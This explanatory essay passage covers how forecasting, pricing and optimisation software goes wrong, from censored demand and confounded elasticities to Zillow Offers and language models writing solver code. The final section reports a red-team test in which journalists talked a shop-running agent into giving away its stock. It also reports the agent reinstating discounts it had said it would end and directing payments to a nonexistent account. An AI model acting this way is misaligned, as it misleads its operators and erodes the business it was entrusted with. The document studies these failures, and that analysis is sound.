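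The theorems give conditions under which protection levels converge, in many cases downwards. The evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, so it shows that the loop can happen but not how much real airlines have lost to it. Kleywegt and colleagues add that some practitioners already knew of the effect.

### Finding out what customers wanted

One remedy is to treat a day on which the shop sells out as a day when demand was at least as large as the order. Suppose the shop orders 80 a day, and sells fewer than 80 on about 25% of days and fewer than 60 on about 9%. If demand follows a bell curve, 80 is 0.67 standard deviations below the mean and 60 is 1.33 below. The 20 units between them are two thirds of a standard deviation, so the standard deviation is 30. This puts mean demand at 100, its true value, even though the shop never sold more than 80.

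This method relies heavily on the bell curve, because the shop has no direct evidence about demand above 80. If demand never exceeded 90, the sales data could look the same, but the shop would order far too much.

Maglaras and Eren (2010), in *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy*, avoid assuming a particular curve. Their program uses the highest-entropy distribution that fits the sales data, which is roughly the one that adds the least information beyond the data. If the airline protects too few seats, it sells out too often, and the program moves some of those observations to higher levels of demand, which raises the protection level. They prove that the protection level converges to the best one in a model where demand for each fare is independent of what the airline offers. The estimate of demand is correct only up to that level, which is enough to set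 the protection level correctly.

van Ryzin and McGill, in *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, skip the forecast and adjust protection levels directly according to how often seats fill up. The newsvendor shop could do something similar by raising its order by 2 units after every day it sells out and lowering it by 1 after every day with leftovers. These changes balance when the shop sells out on one day in three, which happens at an order of about 113. Fixed steps would keep the order moving around that point. Steps that shrink over time would let it settle, but it would then respond slowly if demand changed.

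These methods require data on whether the shop sold out. If it sells all 113 units in stock, another customer may or may not have wanted one, and Maglaras and Eren note that programs unable to distinguish these cases can settle on a stock level one unit too low. They suggest experimenting with stock levels around the apparent best one. False stock records cause a larger problem. If the record shows 5 units when the shelf is empty, the software will treat lost sales as low demand, and the two loops will reinforce each other.

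A shop can also learn by deliberately ordering too much. If it orders 160, it will observe the full demand on about 98% of days. Its expected profit is then 418 a day, only 7 less than the 425 it earns after the spiral has cut its order to 76, so ten days of overstocking would cost about 70. If it knows the standard deviation, ten days of data are enough to reduce its average regret from 77 a day to about 5, so the shop would recover the 70 in about a day. A shop that already orders 113 would lose 84 a day by doing the same and has much less to learn. Overstocking would cost much less for tins than for fresh food.

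### Are miscounts the smaller problem?

The record studies weaken Vermorel's view that counting errors are usually contained and matter less than misread fields. When ECR Retail Loss repeated its counts every week, the share of records that were too high kept growing, while the share that were too low stayed fairly stable. Such errors do not cancel out over time, and a frozen product has no sales that could expose the mistake.

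In a simulation in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy: Causes and Labor Effects* (Chuang and Oliva, 2015), mistakes in recording and shelving had a negligible effect on the accuracy of stock records. Most of the inaccuracy came from stock that disappeared from the shelf or the back room, so theft and damage may deserve more attention than clerical errors.

None of these studies measured misread fields in the same shops, so they don't show which kind of error costs more. The estimates for miscounts also vary widely. Rekik and colleagues report that DeHoratius and Raman used a simulation to estimate the sales lost to freezing at about 1% and considered this a lower bound. The gains in the store trials were 4 to 11%.

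The sales loop is also evidence that the meaning of data matters as well as its accuracy. The shop that sank from 100 to 76 had perfect sales records but mistook them for demand. The airline's figures for high-fare sales were also correct, but what they indicated about customers changed whenever the software changed the number of cheap seats.

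## Pricing errors

Pricing software has to estimate how customers respond to a price, and past sales can mislead it just as high-fare bookings misled the airline. If a shop changes its price only when demand is changing for some other reason, its sales records combine the effects of both changes, and the software may attribute them all to the price.

### A false response to price

Suppose a shop charges 10 for a toy in normal weeks and sells 100. In holiday weeks, when demand is twice as high, it cuts the price to 8 and sells 240. The same cut in a normal week would have raised sales only from 100 to 120. For a change this large, analysts usually calculate the price elasticity as a ratio of logarithms, which gives a true value of

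ln(120/100) / ln(8/10) = −0.8.

A program that has only the prices and sales compares 240 with 100 instead:

ln(240/100) / ln(8/10) = −3.9.

If the elasticity is a constant −e and each unit costs c, the most profitable price is c × e/(e − 1). With a unit cost of 5 and the false elasticity, this is about 6.70. The software charges this price in a normal week and predicts that it will sell 478 toys for a profit of 818. It actually sells about 139, and profit falls from 500 to about 237.

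The price also moved in the wrong direction, because with an elasticity of −0.8, a small price rise increases profit. If normal demand follows the line 200 − 10p, which fits both true figures, the best price is 12.50, which gives a profit of 562.50.

Another ten years of data with the same pattern would only narrow the uncertainty around the software's estimate of −3.9. Labelling the holiday weeks wouldn't help either, because every holiday week in the records has the low price and every normal week has the high one. The shop needs data from some normal weeks at a different price.

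The error can also have the opposite sign. Hotels tend to charge more when demand is high. If the shop did the same and charged 12 in holiday weeks, it would sell 160 toys, and the elasticity estimated from the data would be +2.6. The software would then predict that raising prices attracts customers, and would charge as much as its constraints allowed.

Anyone who compared the forecast of 478 with sales of 139 would notice that something was wrong. The error is harder to notice if the system can change prices by only 5% at a time. At a price of 9.50, the forecast is 122 toys and actual sales are 104, a shortfall that a slow week could explain.

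Pricing software can misestimate the effect of price even when it has data on the other influences on demand, if it models those influences incorrectly. *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* (Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2019) studies a seller whose demand depends nonlinearly on conditions such as the season, while the software uses a linear model. Suppose ice cream sales rise steeply above 25 degrees. On the hottest days, the shop sells more than the software forecast. Because the software also charges more on those days, it attributes part of the extra sales to the high price. The elasticity estimate can become worse than the initial guess, even if the sales, price and temperature records are all correct.

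Their remedy is to add a small random amount to each price. The random part is unrelated to the weather, so any change in sales that follows it must, on average, come from the price. In simulations based on three years of data from a department store chain, this method earned 8 to 20% more revenue than methods that ignored the problem. The simulated customers followed a demand model that the researchers fitted to the data, so gains in real shops could differ.

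Random price changes cost the toy shop money, but it can estimate how much. If it adds or subtracts 0.50 at random in normal weeks, it loses an average of 2.50 a week in profit. With changes of 2, it loses 40 a week. Suppose weekly sales also vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20, and the shop wants to estimate the slope of demand, which is truly −10, with a standard error of 2.5. It would need 256 weeks with the small changes or 16 with the large ones. Both experiments cost 640 in total, so a shop that can tolerate larger swings has good reason to choose the faster experiment.

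### Two elasticities for one product

Ambiguity in the word "price" can cause errors. A manufacturer sets a list price, but the shopkeeper sets the shelf price that customers pay. The elasticity of sales to the list price is therefore the product of how strongly customers respond to the shelf price and how much of a list-price change the shopkeeper passes on (Cadahia Delgado, 2026, *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT*).

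Suppose shoppers have a price elasticity of −4, and the shopkeeper passes on half of any percentage change in the manufacturer's list price. The list-price elasticity is therefore −2, and a manufacturer with a unit cost of 5 should charge a list price of 10. If an analyst enters the shoppers' −4 into the software instead, it will set the list price at 6.67. If the manufacturer sells 100 units at 10, it will sell 225 at the lower price, but profit will fall from 500 to 375. Both elasticities are correct, but using the shoppers' elasticity as the list-price elasticity is a semantic error.

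The share of a list price increase that shopkeepers pass on can also vary with the size of the increase. A shopkeeper who likes to charge 1.99 may absorb a small increase but raise the shelf price to 2.49 after a larger one. An elasticity measured from small changes would then be a poor guide to the effect of large ones.

Cadahia Delgado tested a system with rules for withholding price changes on simulated markets where the true elasticities were known. The system adjusted its estimates for promotions, competitors' prices and the season. When the list price varied freely, the average estimate was −0.96, compared with a true value of −1.11. When list prices moved together with promotions, the typical estimate was −0.10, compared with a true value of −1.19. When they moved with a competitor's price, the typical estimate was +0.25, which has the wrong sign. These markets were deliberately difficult,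 so the results don't show how often real estimates are this bad. But in a check on public supermarket data, each extra unit of predicted response to a price change came with only 0.22 units of actual response.

### Leaving out the competitors

Much pricing software models demand as if the seller had no competitors. One defence is that the sales data come from a competitive market, so the fitted model may include the effect of competition anyway. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) examines this idea by studying two sellers who each repeatedly fit a demand model to their own prices and sales and then set the price that looks best.

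In one study of two sellers who set prices using an incorrect model, prices could settle at the Nash equilibrium, where neither seller would gain by changing its price alone. Prices could also settle at the level the sellers would choose if they cooperated, or at many other levels, depending on where they started. The sellers could end up better off than if both had used the correct model.

Suppose two landlords each let 120 − 10p + 4r flats, where p is the landlord's own rent and r is the competitor's. A landlord who raises the rent by 1 loses 10 tenants if the competitor's rent stays the same, but only 6 if the competitor also raises the rent by 1. When both rents rise together, software that omits the competitor's rent will attribute the smaller loss to the landlord's own increase and underestimate how sensitive tenants are to rent.

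| Change in the competitor's rent when a landlord raises theirs by 1 | Tenants the software expects to lose | Rent both landlords settle on | Revenue for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.50 | 562.50 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8.57 | 588 |
| 1 | 6 | 10.00 | 600 |

The Nash equilibrium rent is 7.50 and the cooperative rent is 10. At 10, each program is making a costly mistake by the usual measure, regret. Either landlord could earn 640, which is 40 more, by cutting the rent to 8 while the other stayed at 10. But if both landlords corrected their software, each would earn 37.50 less. The tenants bear the cost of this specification error, and the landlords have little reason to look for it.

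Such an outcome matters in practice only if the prices actually come to move together. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, note that Cooper and colleagues had shown only which outcomes were possible, by constructing short price histories that would hold prices at a chosen level. Baek and colleagues instead let the sellers begin with independent random prices. If the sellers start at similar levels on the same side of the Nash price, they all adjust in the same direction. Their prices become correlated, and each program then underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price, which keeps prices high without any communication or threats.

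When sellers start with the same average price and very little variation, the theory predicts the final price. Landlords who start at around 6 would end at 10, those who start at 9 would stay there, and those who start at 11 would come down to 10. This result applies to an unlimited number of rounds, but in simulations based on the Greater Boston rental market, prices also rose above the Nash level within limited periods.

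Other research finds that experiments can prevent this. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) models sellers who keep testing prices instead of experimenting only at the start. If the tests are independent, or each seller can observe all the competitors' prices, prices reach the Nash level. If the tests are positively correlated, sellers who can't observe one another can end up charging more. Tests can be correlated without any agreement, for example because a shared pricing service updates many clients' prices on the same schedule. Positive correlation doesn't always raise prices, however. In one of the paper's examples, small sellers observe one major seller and prices end up below the Nash level.

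A simple price cap sometimes helps a seller whose software ignores competition. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) shows that matching a competitor's price whenever the software recommends a higher one can be profitable, provided the competitor is charging close to the Nash price. If one landlord charges 7.50 and the other's software recommends 10, matching raises the second landlord's revenue from 500 to 562.50. The shop that matched a competitor's clearance price made a loss because this condition was not met. The paper also finds that a cap usually adds nothing when the algorithm's decisions approach the best ones as data accumulate.

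### When a wrong model finds the right price

A seller can sometimes find the right price with a wrong demand model. Besbes and Zeevi (2015), in *On the (Surprising) Sufficiency of Linear Models for Dynamic Pricing*, prove that a seller who fits a straight line to a curved demand relation can still reach the price with the highest revenue. The seller tries two prices close together, fits a line to the sales at each, calculates the best price for that line, and then repeats the process around the new price.

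Suppose true demand is 100 × e^(−p/2), so revenue is highest at a price of 2, and the seller starts at 4.50. If chance has no effect on sales and the two test prices are very close, the line is tangent to the true curve at the current price, and each new price is half the old one plus 1. The prices are then 4.50, 3.25, 2.63, 2.31, 2.16 and so on, with the distance from 2 halving each time.

The final line is still wrong at almost every price. For example, it predicts no sales at a price of 4, where the shop would sell 13.5 units. But at a price of 2 it matches the true curve in both height and slope, so it correctly shows that a small price change in either direction would not raise revenue, which is all the seller needs to know to stop changing the price.

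In simulations of 1,000 periods with moderate noise, the method earned 92 to 97% of the highest possible revenue when the true relation was curved and 91 to 95% when it was a straight line, so wrongly assuming a straight line lost little revenue. With twice as much noise, the worst result for a curved relation was 80%.

The proof requires several conditions. There is one seller, and the demand curve stays the same. The test prices must get closer together, but slowly enough for the noise to average out. The curve also must not bend too sharply. If λ(p) is demand at price p, the condition is

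λ(p) × |λ″(p)| / (2 × λ′(p)²) < 1.

For the exponential curve in the example, the left-hand side is exactly one half, so the distance to the best price halves each time.

The software must also be free to adjust both the height and the slope of its line. If a programmer fixes the predicted demand at its true value of 100 when the price is zero, the software can adjust only the slope. It then settles at a price of 1.39 instead of 2, for revenue of 69.3 instead of 73.6. With other curves and settings, the price can swing back and forth forever. Besbes and Zeevi warn that a seller might mistake these swings for changes in the market.

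Old data can also prevent the method from working. The proof uses only the latest batch of sales. In a simulation that kept all past sales and started at a price of 4.50, the price after 10,000 periods was most often around 2.75, which loses about 5.5% of the possible revenue. The early sales at high prices kept the fitted line from matching the demand curve near the best price.

The toy shop fails these conditions because its demand shifts at the same time as its price, and the landlords fail them because they compete. A more flexible demand curve would not help either. Besbes and Zeevi's result is therefore reason to worry less about the shape of the demand curve, but not about what caused the price changes in the data.

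### Rules that react to each other

Some pricing software follows other sellers' prices without estimating demand. In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how he watched the two prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

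0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684.

At that rate, the higher price takes ten rounds to rise from $2.2 million to the peak of $23,698,655.93. It would have taken about 51 days to reach the peak from $134.97, the price bordeebook asked after someone intervened.

Each rule made some sense on its own. The first seller probably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen suspects that the second did not own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if a customer ordered one, so it had to charge more than that copy cost. Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price. Together they raised prices without limit because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1 and neither seller had set a maximum.

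If the product is less than 1, prices fall. The sellers of the fly book lost at most a sale, but a seller whose price is far too low can lose its stock. On 12 December 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts sellers' prices to keep them competitive, cut the prices of many items on Amazon's British site to a penny. Fortune (2014) described a self-reinforcing loop and losses of up to $30,000. The fault began at about 7 p.m. and the company had a fix by 8 p.m., according to ChannelX. MCV reports that one seller estimated customers had placed 1,600 orders before he learned of the fault, and that another sold 59 mobile phones to one customer for a penny each. Some sellers could not cancel orders because Amazon had already marked the goods as dispatched.

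Ordinary undercutting would have been slower. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1% per round, a price of £10 takes about 340 rounds to reach a penny, so falling that far in an hour would require a round roughly every ten seconds. A programming bug is therefore a more likely cause than two sensible pricing rules interacting badly. Whatever the cause, a minimum price enforced outside the repricing tool would have limited the losses.

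A repricing tool can also act on false data. In *Possible Pricing Error*, a discussion on Amazon's seller forum, several sellers complained that Amazon's data feed had added incorrect shipping charges to their listings. One wrote that a repricing tool had subtracted the charge from the item's price, so £6 items sold for 67p. If that is right, the tool set prices as if customers were paying the other £5.33 for delivery. The seller reported more than 300 sales and expected to lose £2 to £3 on each.

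The public often learns of more recent faults through news of a bargain, which reveals little about the cause. Deccan Chronicle's *Coles Website, App Crash After Viral Alcohol Pricing Glitch* (2026) reports that the website and app of the Australian retailer Coles crashed in August 2026 as shoppers rushed to buy Jack Daniel's drinks at 80% off. Several errors could produce such a discount, such as a typing mistake or a program reading "20% off" as "charge 20% of the price".

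Pricing software can also cause trouble without malfunctioning. Fortune (2026) argues that Ticketmaster's pricing algorithm had worked as designed when a subcommittee opened an inquiry into the company's role in rising ticket prices, and that nobody had defined how far prices could go. On that account, the company had left out a constraint that its customers cared about. This is an interpretation, and a seller may also know that customers will object and decide that the revenue is worth it.

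### Zillow Offers

The American property website Zillow used price estimates to buy homes and lost heavily. Its "Zestimate" had given the public an estimated value for each home since 2006. In 2018 the company launched Zillow Offers, which made owners quick cash offers, renovated the homes it bought and resold them. *When Strength Turns Into Weakness* (Gudigantala and Mehrotra, 2024) reconstructs the business from company filings and press reports.

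Zillow began cautiously in 2018, when it bought 686 homes and its pricing experts checked and adjusted the algorithm's bids. Rich Barton became chief executive in February 2019 and set a target of $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years, which required buying and selling about 15,000 homes a quarter. Zillow bought only 4,162 homes in all of 2020, when the pandemic interrupted purchases.

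In early 2021 Zillow started "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster. It used the Zestimate directly as its cash offer for some homes and stopped its experts from changing the algorithm's values. It also sometimes bid many thousands of dollars above the algorithm's price, a practice staff called "offer calibration". It cut the fee it charged owners to 1%, while its competitor Opendoor charged 5%.

Purchases rose to 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third. Zillow sold only 2,086 and 3,032 homes in those quarters, so its inventory grew by more than 8,300 homes. Zillow Offers lost $421 million in the third quarter, and in November Barton announced that the business would close.

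Barton mainly blamed forecasting, saying that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". The Zestimate's published accuracy was a poor guide to this risk. Its median error was 2.4% for homes already on the market and 7.49% for others, but Zillow measured those errors against sale prices on the day of sale. Zillow Offers needed to know what a home would sell for months later, after renovation, on a date it could not predict. Relying on an estimate of today's value to set a bid is therefore a specification error, even if the estimate is accurate.

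Forecast error alone does not explain why Zillow did so badly. Gudigantala and Mehrotra point out that its competitors faced the same market without comparable losses, and that home prices were rising in 2021. They suggest that Zillow's models may have been less mature, but put more weight on its operating decisions.

Another possible explanation is that owners accepted mainly the offers that were too high. Owners often know about problems, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour, that are missing from the software's data. If the company bids what the software estimates and owners sell only when the bid is at least the home's true value, the company will overpay for the homes it buys, even if the estimates are right on average across all homes.

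| Bid | Homes bought per 100 offers | Average overpayment | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% below the estimate | 16 | $7,900 | $125,000 |
| Equal to the estimate | 50 | $12,000 | $598,000 |
| 3% above the estimate | 73 | $15,900 | $1,153,000 |

This resembles the optimiser's curse, except that the owners do the selecting. The table probably exaggerates the effect, because some owners will accept less than the full value for a quick sale. The fee mattered because 5% brings in about $15,000 a home, enough to cover the table's average overpayment when bids equal the estimate, while 1% brings in about $3,000.

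Selection by owners affects every company that buys homes this way, so it doesn't explain why Zillow's losses were so much larger either. The growth target fits both the timing and the difference from competitors. Zillow raised its bids, cut its fee and removed its experts' checks to buy more homes, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. In the example, the 3% premium would remain even with a perfect estimate, so the average overpayment at the highest bid would fall from $15,900 to $9,000. Better forecasting could therefore have reduced the losses but not eliminated them.

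Gudigantala and Mehrotra make a persuasive case but do not divide the $421 million among the causes. Zillow also had trouble finding contractors in a labour shortage, which left homes unsold for longer. When it realised that it was overpaying for homes, it cut spending on renovations, and some contractors stopped working for it, which caused further delays. The company's average profit per home was positive from the end of 2020 until the third quarter of 2021, but that average excluded unsold homes, including those it could not sell at its asking price.

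Zillow's managers knowingly used the number of homes bought as a proxy for the long-term success of the business. Barton considered Opendoor and similar companies an existential threat, so he may have been willing to accept some losses to catch up. The software estimated what a home was worth and the managers decided how much more to pay, so its estimates could not show whether accepting losses would be a good bet.

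## When a language model writes the model or runs the shop

In the cases so far, people wrote the objective, the constraints and the demand relation. Increasingly, a planner describes the problem in ordinary words, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) writes the mathematics and the solver code. In some experiments, a language model orders stock and sets prices itself, with no mathematical formulation and a goal of only a sentence or two.

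A translation from words to code can fail loudly or silently. The failure is loud if the code crashes or the solver reports that no decision satisfies the constraints. It is silent if the code runs and the solver returns "optimal" for a problem other than the one described. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls silent failures semantic errors, a term that here covers more than misreading a data field. In its tests, a language model wrote solver code for a set of problems called IndustryOR, and silent errors were more common than loud ones. When the model reviewed its own work three times, it corrected 66.7% of the loud errors but only 21.4% of the silent ones. A crash produces an error message that the model can use, whereas a silent error gives it no new information.

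### One missing term

Suppose a shop needs 100 units in each of the next four weeks and starts with none. A delivery costs 60, whatever its size, and each unit left at the end of a week costs 0.50 to store. The planner asks for the cheapest delivery schedule. Let xₜ be the units delivered at the start of week t and Iₜ the stock left at the end of it, and let yₜ be 1 if there is a delivery that week and 0 if not. A correct formulation minimises the four-week total of

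60 × yₜ + 0.50 × Iₜ,

subject to two rules in every week:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 100 and xₜ ≤ 400 × yₜ.

The first rule carries stock over from week to week and forbids negative quantities. The second allows goods to arrive only if the shop pays for a delivery.

| Formulation | Deliveries | Cost the solver reports | Cost the shop pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 in weeks 1 and 3 | 220 | 220 |
| Storage cost missing | 400 in week 1 | 60 | 360 |
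| yₜ may be a fraction | 100 every week | 60 | 240 |

Without the storage term, a second delivery only adds to the cost, so the solver orders everything at once. If yₜ can be a fraction, the solver plans a quarter of a delivery each week at a quarter of the price, but the shop then pays for four whole deliveries.

Anyone who knew that the right total was 220 would catch both errors, but this check can miss others. Suppose the supplier's contract also requires exactly two deliveries, and the language model writes "at most two". The best schedule under either rule has two deliveries and costs 220, so the faulty formulation passes the check. If the supplier later raises the delivery charge to 250, the correct schedule costs 600, while the faulty formulation produces a schedule with a single delivery of 400 units for 550. The shop then breaks its contract and has to find room for twice as many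 units.

### The right answer from the wrong formulation

In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how often a correct total hides such an error. They started with 484 problems from five existing test collections. Six experts certified a formulation and working code for each problem. Thirteen language models then formulated every problem, and experts checked all 6,292 results by hand.

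The experts sorted the errors into four types. In an objective error, the formulation might minimise something that should be maximised or leave out a cost. In a variable error, it might allow fractions of a delivery. In a constraint error, it might use "at most" instead of "exactly". In an implementation error, the formulation is right but the code departs from it, for example by omitting a constraint.

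Among answers with the right optimal value, the share with a wrong formulation ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model trained for this task. Across all thirteen models, it was 580 out of 4,788, or about 12%. The choice of test also changes which model looks best. SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B, another model trained for the task, found the right value most often, in 90.3% of cases, but ranked seventh for fully correct answers, with 71.9%.

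A wrong formulation can still produce a correct order. For example, one that allows fractional deliveries gives the right schedule whenever its best solution happens to contain only whole numbers. The error can then stay hidden until the data change, so it is more dangerous for a shop that reruns the same code every night than for someone who solves a problem once.

Only 92 of the 6,292 results had an objective error, compared with 1,126 that had a variable error. This is encouraging for translating a stated objective into a model, but test problems usually state what to maximise or minimise, so the language models did not have to work out what an owner wanted.

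OptArgus detects these errors by first prompting a language model to choose which of four specialist prompts to apply to a formulation. Each specialist prompt covers one family of error, and the system then merges their findings. Li and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single prompt that did the whole job, using the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They tested the 484 certified cases and another 1,266 cases, each containing one error planted by experts.

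| Result | Single prompt | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cases with no false alarm | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Planted errors placed in the right family | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Planted errors identified exactly | 33.9% | 40.3% |

OptArgus had an F1 score of 0.62 on the errors that language models had made themselves, compared with 0.52 for the single prompt. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

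Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they expected too few errors on these problems to be worth studying, though they note that such models can still fail on harder ones. OptArgus would also be less useful for checking a model that makes few errors. If a strong model got 20 of 1,000 formulations wrong, OptArgus would raise about 144 false alarms among the other 980 at the rate in the table, so at least seven out of eight warnings would be false.

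### Searching for a better formulation

SemOPT is meant to both detect errors and correct them. Zhou and colleagues trained a small language model to score how well a program matches a problem description. They trained it on pairs of programs that both ran, only one of which was correct, and created more incorrect examples by planting errors in correct programs. When another model writes code for a new problem, SemOPT accepts it if the score is high enough. Otherwise it searches through alternative approaches, formulations and programs, so it can abandon a bad approach instead of patching its equations.

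They compared SemOPT with ten other methods on seven sets of problems. The three harder sets gave these results, with GPT-4.1 Nano writing the code for SemOPT:

| Problem set | Single plain request | Best rival method | SemOPT's chosen answer | At least one SemOPT answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 47.6% | 59.5% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| ComplexLP | 41.4% | 80.2% | 82.9% | 86.5% |
| ComplexOR | 44.4% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

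The paper's headline gain of 7.6 percentage points over the best competing method comes from the last column, which counts a problem as solved if any of several answers is correct. A planner with no answer key has to use the answer SemOPT chooses. When only that answer counts, the average gain is 3.7 points, and SemOPT still gets more than a third of the IndustryOR problems wrong.

These scores also depend on matching the known optimal value, a test that OptArgus showed to be unreliable. Part of the training does too, since a sampled program counts as right if it reaches that value. The scorer could therefore learn to approve "at most two" wherever it happens to give the right total. The planted errors reduce this risk because they count as wrong whatever value they produce. Zhou and colleagues also compared formulations directly on 100 linear problems, partly by human audit, and SemOPT still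 beat the strongest specially trained rival.

Larger models did not help much once SemOPT was correcting their code. SemOPT solved between 75.7% and 82.0% of the ComplexLP problems with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 mini or Qwen3-Max, slightly fewer than with GPT-4.1 Nano.

### Repairs that turn loud errors into silent ones

An optimisation model that the solver rejects cannot lead to an order, but a careless repair can remove that protection. If a plan fails because somebody entered a factory's capacity as 5 instead of 500, a language model could delete the capacity limit, and the solver would then accept plans for more than the factory can make.

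*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) tested repairs of this kind on 976 generated models of supply chains with two to five stages, such as a shop, a warehouse and a factory. Each model contained one of ten types of deliberate error. Nine types left the solver with no feasible plan. With the tenth, the solver still produced a plan, but it kept stock in the wrong place because the model made storage near the factory more expensive than storage near the customer, when the reverse was true.

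The language model had up to 20 steps to make a broken plan solvable. It could use the solver to find a small set of conflicting constraints, then change or delete constraints. Once the plan could be solved, the system applied checks based on inventory theory, such as whether orders swung wildly from week to week. If the plan failed these checks, the model had up to three more attempts.

| System, on 284 test problems | Made solvable | Made solvable and passed the checks |
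|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 general models | 27.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | 42.2% |
| Two small models trained for the task | 97.2% | 81.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with GPT-5.2 for the best result among the general models. The small models had trained on the same ten types of error they were tested on, although in different supply chains. Their lead is therefore good evidence that training helps models repair known types of error, but weaker evidence that the small models could repair an error nobody had anticipated.

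Going by the difference between the two columns, the solver could have returned a plan that failed a check on up to 15.5% of the problems with the trained models and up to 11.3% with GPT-5.2. A firm that looked only at the solver's status could use such a plan without noticing the failure.

Even the last column may overstate success. The way Ao and colleagues planted the errors meant that a correct repair might fail some checks, so they switched those checks off. When the error was a reversed sign in the link between a shop's orders and a warehouse's demand, the only remaining check concerned costs, and a repair that deleted the link altogether might pass it.

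The silent storage-cost error was one of the easiest to repair, and the general models fixed it 87.3% of the time on average. But a check had already shown them that the costs were inconsistent. Writing that check was most of the work, and whoever wrote it had to know what a sensible cost structure looked like.

Newer models did not always do better here. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 30.3% of the problems, slightly fewer than the much smaller and older Qwen 2.5-7B. All these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make fewer translation errors. But even a perfect translation would lack whatever the planner left out. If nobody mentions that a disappointed customer may take future business elsewhere, the newsvendor shop's software will still order 113 units instead of 125.

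### A shop run from a few sentences

Owners who let a language model make the decisions leave much more unspecified. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as web search, email and a shop's price list. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent that ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, built the set-up and restocked the shelves. The agent, called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first phase.

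In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the core of the agent's instruction, which was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products bought from wholesalers. The agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It was not to order much more than it had room for, which was about 10 products in each slot of the machine and about 30 of each product in inventory. It had no demand relation or cost formula.

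The shop lost money in the first phase. For the second, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions and added better tools. It also gave Claudius a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic made these changes during the same period, while its employees were also growing tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the newer models alone.

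PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an agent into giving away its whole inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Anthropic had invited them to look for weaknesses, so the result shows how badly the agent could fail under attack, not how it would perform in ordinary trading.

Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent based on Google's Gemini, with people making the coffee. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that the agent was told to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the details itself. In roughly its first month the café took $5,700 in sales and used more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Three days after that article, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed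 an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presented the same café as a success. A busy café can still lose money while it covers its opening costs, and a month is too short to tell whether this one would recover. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report from the news site SFGATE that an AI-run shop in San Francisco had no customers and was losing money fast.

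### Why the shops lost money

Several losses came from missing or false information. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes, a novelty that Anthropic's employees kept requesting, without looking up what they cost. According to Anthropic, the shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought many cubes to sell for less than it had paid. In the second phase, the stock list always showed the purchase cost. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

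The café's agent ordered 6,000 napkins, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that it had forgotten earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can use at one time. Suppose an agent orders 1,000 napkins every morning it finds fewer than 500 on the shelf, and deliveries take four days. If it forgets each order overnight, it will have ordered 4,000 before the first napkins arrive. Ordinary replenishment software avoids this by counting units already on order along with those on the shelf.

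The agent also bought canned tomatoes, which no dish on the menu used. Forgetting does not explain that purchase, which looks like incompetence. Many of Claudius's decisions look incompetent too. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where employees could take one free. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. On an item that costs $2 and sells for $3, that discount would remove three quarters of the profit. After an employee pointed this out, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

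Every one of these losses reduced profit, so they did not come from pursuing the stated goal too hard. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training to be helpful made it too willing to please customers. If so, the agent gave weight to pleasing customers, which the instruction had never mentioned. But poor judgement would produce many of the same discounts, and the experiment did not distinguish between the two explanations.

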